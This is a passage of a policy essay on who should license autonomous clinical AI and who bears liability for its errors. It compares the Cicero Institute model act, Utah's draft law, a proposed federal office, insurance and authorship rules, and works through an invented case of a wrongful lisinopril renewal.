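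The group would send its recommendations to the medical board, which can only advise the officials who decide. Meanwhile the office had assembled its own advisory group, which the State of Utah described in slides for the board. Its members include several clinicians, a partner in a venture capital firm and Michelle Mello, who had criticised the pilot. The office also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

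A rule requiring the state to send each proposal to the medical board 60 days before launch, and to publish a written answer to any objection, would have prevented most of this dispute. Without a veto, the board couldn't block a competitor, but officials could no longer leave it out of the process.

### The Cicero Institute's separate board

The Cicero Institute, founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants to take the decision away from medical boards. Its model act would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, under a new board attached to the state's licensing division. The governor would appoint all nine members and could remove them without giving a reason. Four would be health professionals, one would represent the public, and four would have expertise in fields such as health technology, AI or patient safety. Employees of AI companies could qualify for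 the last four seats.

The division's director makes most decisions, and the board only advises. But any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or makes it harder to enter the market, needs a two-thirds vote of the board. The director must also find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. A two-thirds vote takes six of the nine members, so any four can block a restriction, including the four in the technology and administration seats. The director can relax a rule without asking the board.

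Other provisions point the same way:

- If the director doesn't decide on a complete application within 90 days (or 120 in some cases), the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days on its own sworn statement that it meets the minimum requirements.
- The director may cap the number of patients during the two-year provisional period. The cap doesn't apply to patients with several chronic conditions, among others, if a doctor refers them.
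- No other licensing board may restrict the use of a licensed AI service.

The Cicero Institute defends the act by arguing that consumer apps already give medical advice with no oversight, and that a licensed service would at least carry insurance and face discipline. This is a good argument for licensing some systems, but the act leaves out many of those apps. It exempts "advisory" AI, which makes suggestions directly to patients, when the condition is chronic and not critical. High blood pressure usually qualifies, so a general chatbot could probably advise someone about stopping lisinopril without a licence.

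The act's safeguards against doctors capturing the board would make it easier for AI companies to capture it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) similarly criticizes the act's two-thirds rule, limits on damages and insurance provisions for serving AI companies' interests. A fairer rule would require the same majority to tighten a restriction as to loosen one and bar anyone with a financial stake in an applicant from voting.

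An earlier version, the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, reached the legislature in March 2026. It would have created an 11-member "board of autonomous medical practice" that granted licences itself. Restrictions would have needed eight votes, or two-thirds of the board rounded up, so the four technology and administration members could again have blocked them. At a hearing on 24 March, a Cicero lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for independent doctors, wanted a trained person to remain as a safety check. House lawmakers advanced the bill that day, but BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) shows no further progress. The bill did not pass, and neither did a similar one in Idaho.

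The institute has revised its text at least twice since then. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model state laws, has posted it as a draft policy (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*). Versions are likely to appear in more states in 2027.

Unions of nurses and resident doctors oppose the act. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, from a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports their fear that hospitals would buy AI instead of hiring staff, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a resident doctor in Maryland, expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if AI takes over routine visits. The unions also worry that hospitals might use the act's "anti-protectionism" language to challenge minimum staffing rules. The objectors' jobs are at stake, but that doesn't make them wrong. A legislator could settle the worry about staffing rules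 by adding a sentence to the bill.

Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold licences, according to Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). That would protect the meaning of a doctor's licence, but the state would still need some other form of permission for AI. The American Medical Association takes a middle position in a framework published in October 2026, which uses the word "licensure" for AI but defines it as authorisation to work in a specific clinical role, not a licence to practise medicine.

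### A federal office

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. The office would certify autonomous clinical AI, and its certificates would bind the states, which would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Developers' fees would pay for the office, as they help pay for the FDA, and bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies would help set the standards. Penn LDI quotes Bergman as advising states not to certify clinical competence themselves.

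A single office could afford better tests than fifty boards, and a company that failed couldn't apply elsewhere. Under the Cicero act, by contrast, a state would normally have to accept a company that already had an unrestricted licence from another state, unless the other state's rules protected patients much less. The most lenient states could then set the standard for the rest, within limits that would have to be argued case by case.

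A federal office would have some reason to keep applicants happy if their fees paid its staff, and a mistaken approval would reach the whole country at once. Examination fees are less of a risk if the office charges the same whether a system passes or fails, and if Congress pays for the monitoring afterwards. The office also needs a law that Congress hasn't passed. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes an earlier bill that would let an AI system prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Either government could then stop a bad system, but also a good one.

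In the meantime, states could agree to use one examination and share the results, as they do for doctors. Each state would still decide what it would allow a passing system to do. Bressman recommends something close to this for states that can't wait for Congress.

### A wrong renewal

A doctor who loses a licence at 45 may lose twenty years of income, a reputation and the only work they trained for. A chatbot has none of these, so a certifier needs to find a person or company with something similar to lose.

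Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril for two years. Last month her lips swelled after a meal, and she blamed the prawns. When the renewal chatbot asks about allergies, she types "maybe shellfish", and it renews the drug for 90 days. Two weeks later her tongue swells and blocks her airway, and she spends four days on a ventilator. She loses $100,000 in medical bills and wages, and a jury would value her suffering at $400,000. (The case and the figures are invented, but lisinopril can cause this kind of swelling even after years of use.)

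She needs somebody to compensate her. The public needs somebody to stop careless people from doing the same work again, and other patients need somebody to change the chatbot. When one doctor is involved, the doctor usually does part of all three tasks. With an AI system, the tasks can easily fall to different people, or to nobody.

### The person who signs

Courts hold the signing lawyer responsible for a brief, whoever or whatever wrote it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and many others have been fined since. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025, when he was adding several a day, so the total has probably more than doubled since.

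Some judges have concluded that fines don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. But more than half of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, whom no bar can discipline. Punishing lawyers also doesn't change the software, which can go on inventing cases for others.

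In medicine, the equivalent is the doctor who approves each renewal. If she spent only a few seconds on it, she may deserve some blame, but busy doctors often miss errors planted in AI drafts. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for the failure of a system they barely control. A company could then hire a few doctors mainly to take the blame.

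Utah's draft law of November 2026 would make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility for errors by having a doctor sign off on its AI's output. As Nonalgorithmic describes the draft, meaningful review requires a clinician with the authority to reject the output, and review doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs, too little time or too little information. A doctor who approved 60 renewals an hour might therefore not count as a reviewer, in which case the company couldn't use her signature as a defence.

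The draft also protects the clinician who relies on AI in good faith. It presumes that she met the standard of care if nothing the system showed her could reasonably have revealed the error. In the invented case, the two sides would argue over whether the words "maybe shellfish" could reasonably have revealed it. The patient's lawyer would say that any doctor who sees a possible allergy in someone on lisinopril should ask whether the patient's lips swelled, and a jury would decide.

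Juries may judge doctors partly by what the AI did. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarises, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on the brain. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but only 49% did when they also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Doctors who fear such verdicts may follow the AI even when they have doubts. A certifier can reduce this pressure by publishing each system's error rates, so that a jury knows how often a reasonable doctor would overrule it.

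### The firm as licence holder

A regulator can also license an organisation and hold it to its promises. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims courts. The software drafts the letters and court documents, and the client must approve each step. The software may not suggest case law, where invented citations are most likely. Named solicitors answer for everything the firm sends out, and the firm must carry professional insurance. Later that year Arizona, which lets non-lawyers own law firms, licensed Eudia Counsel, a firm set up by an AI company.

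Garfield's arrangement works well partly because the task is narrow. It also works because the firm does little else, so losing its authorisation would end the business, much as losing a licence ends a professional's career. A large technology company would lose little if it lost permission for one product. A regulator can partly compensate by requiring named people to answer for the system, as Garfield's solicitors do, and by counting a lost licence against the company's other applications.

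American states have traditionally resisted granting licences to companies. Many forbid corporations to practise medicine, partly for fear that shareholders would influence treatment. The Cicero act would waive such bans for licensed AI providers. To address that fear, it forbids these providers to put advertising into consultations or steer patients to an affiliated pharmacy unless the patient really benefits. These rules are sensible, and a state could copy them without the rest of the act.

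### The developer and its insurer

Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI system. The AI office has since told the medical board that the company's terms now explain more clearly who is liable. Insurance compensates injured patients, and an insurer that expects to lose money may demand changes before anyone is hurt.

But insurers designed malpractice cover for doctors, whose mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another. The Cicero act gives $1 million per case and $3 million in total as an example of adequate cover, though it tells companies to take the number of patients into account. If the chatbot makes the same mistake with 50 patients a year and ten of them end up like the woman on the ventilator, their claims come to $5 million, and the $3 million runs out after the sixth. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that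 several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, partly because a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

A certifier should therefore base the minimum insurance cover on the number of patients one fault could harm before somebody stops it. This chatbot would need at least $5 million of cover for a fault that went unnoticed for a year.

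Most injured patients never claim, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. A company will pay for a repair, on financial grounds alone, only if

repair cost < number of injuries × share who claim × payment per claim

Suppose a fault injures ten patients a year, each injury does $500,000 of harm, and 2% of injured patients claim that amount. The company would expect to pay $100,000 a year in claims. A $200,000 repair would prevent $5 million of harm, but the company would save money by leaving the fault in place. If the certifier made the company find all ten patients from its records and tell them what had happened, and half then claimed, the fault would cost the company $2.5 million. A duty to tell patients may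 improve safety more than a larger fine would.

The Cicero act weakens this incentive by limiting damages for suffering while a company has a provisional licence, except in cases of gross negligence. If a state set the limit at $250,000, the woman would receive $350,000 instead of $500,000. The act also requires companies to keep a copy of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But it exempts components the company can't access, such as another company's language model, which in many chatbots produces the decision.

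### Liability that moves with autonomy

Bressman's group would shift liability from the clinician and the hospital to the developer as a system works more independently. This makes sense because whoever is best able to prevent an error should pay for it. In Doctronic's first phase, that is largely the doctor who reads each renewal. By the third phase, when doctors see at most one renewal in ten, it is nearly always the company.

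The parties would argue over the middle phase. A doctor who reviews the renewal the day after the pharmacy fills it might have prevented the harm by reviewing it sooner. If the law divides liability among several parties, each has a reason to blame the others while the patient waits for compensation.

Utah's draft avoids much of this because anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider. That covers the developer and anyone who can in practice configure, restrict or switch off the system. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and they would have to divide it among themselves. A hospital that adjusts a company's chatbot could be liable too, which might discourage hospitals from adding their own safeguards. The legislature could fix this by exempting changes that only make a system more cautious.

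### Authors who can't answer

Journals faced a version of this problem when researchers began to list ChatGPT as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy and integrity. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper. Other publishers adopted similar rules, and human authors must disclose how they used AI.

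The hardest tests of authorship rules have come in mathematics. By late 2026, OpenAI was signing papers as a company, while Anthropic was listing its model Claude as the author (Quanta Magazine, *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, 2026). The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

The companies have a reasonable case for giving AI credit. If Claude found a proof, a byline with only human names would mislead readers about where it came from. But a byline also identifies who is responsible for the paper. OpenAI can correct a paper, withdraw it and be sued over it, while Claude can do none of these unless somebody at Anthropic arranges it. This matters less for a theorem, because a proof checker can confirm the reasoning no matter who signs it. A paper on whether a drug prevents strokes has no such check, so readers need a person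 who has seen the data and can explain an odd result.

Some medical journals already separate the two jobs by asking one author to act as guarantor, the person who takes responsibility for the whole study. A prescription could do the same by naming the model version that issued the renewal, which an investigator needs to know, and a person at the company who answers for it. The Cicero act comes close by requiring the company to appoint a doctor as medical director to oversee safety. But under the act, the appointment alone doesn't make the director liable for the AI's output, so the person best placed to act as guarantor has much less reason to do so.

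### Who pays, who is barred and who changes the chatbot

The woman on the ventilator would be treated very differently under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays her | Who can lose permission to work | Who has to change the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs each renewal | The doctor's insurer | The doctor | Nobody, unless the doctor reports the fault |
| A clinic holds the licence | The clinic's insurer | The clinic and its named professionals | The clinic, if it controls the software; otherwise its supplier |
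| The developer holds the licence, under the Cicero act | The developer's insurer, up to the limit on damages | The developer | The developer |
| Liability moves with autonomy, as Bressman's group proposes | The doctor and hospital at first, later the developer | The AI system, and the doctor for careless supervision | The developer, if the board orders repairs |
| Utah's draft law, for systems that act before review | Anyone who controls the system, in full | The company, if the state cancels its agreement | Whoever controls the system |
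| An unlicensed general chatbot | Possibly nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless a court or the company decides |

Requiring a doctor's signature protects other patients least. It can lead to compensation and punishment, but the chatbot can still make the same mistake again. Licensing the developer protects them much better, because the company that pays and risks its licence can also fix every copy of the chatbot. But no individual at the company has much to lose, and investors may treat fines as a business cost.

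A certifier can combine the better parts of these arrangements. The developer would pay the patient in full if she proved that the renewal was wrong and had injured her, even if she could not prove carelessness. It could then recover a share from a clinic or doctor who had ignored a warning. The guarantor would have the power to switch the chatbot off without asking the company's managers, and would be barred from the role for hiding or ignoring a fault. The guarantor would not be punished for an honest mistake reported quickly, since expecting punishment for every error would discourage the guarantor from looking for them.
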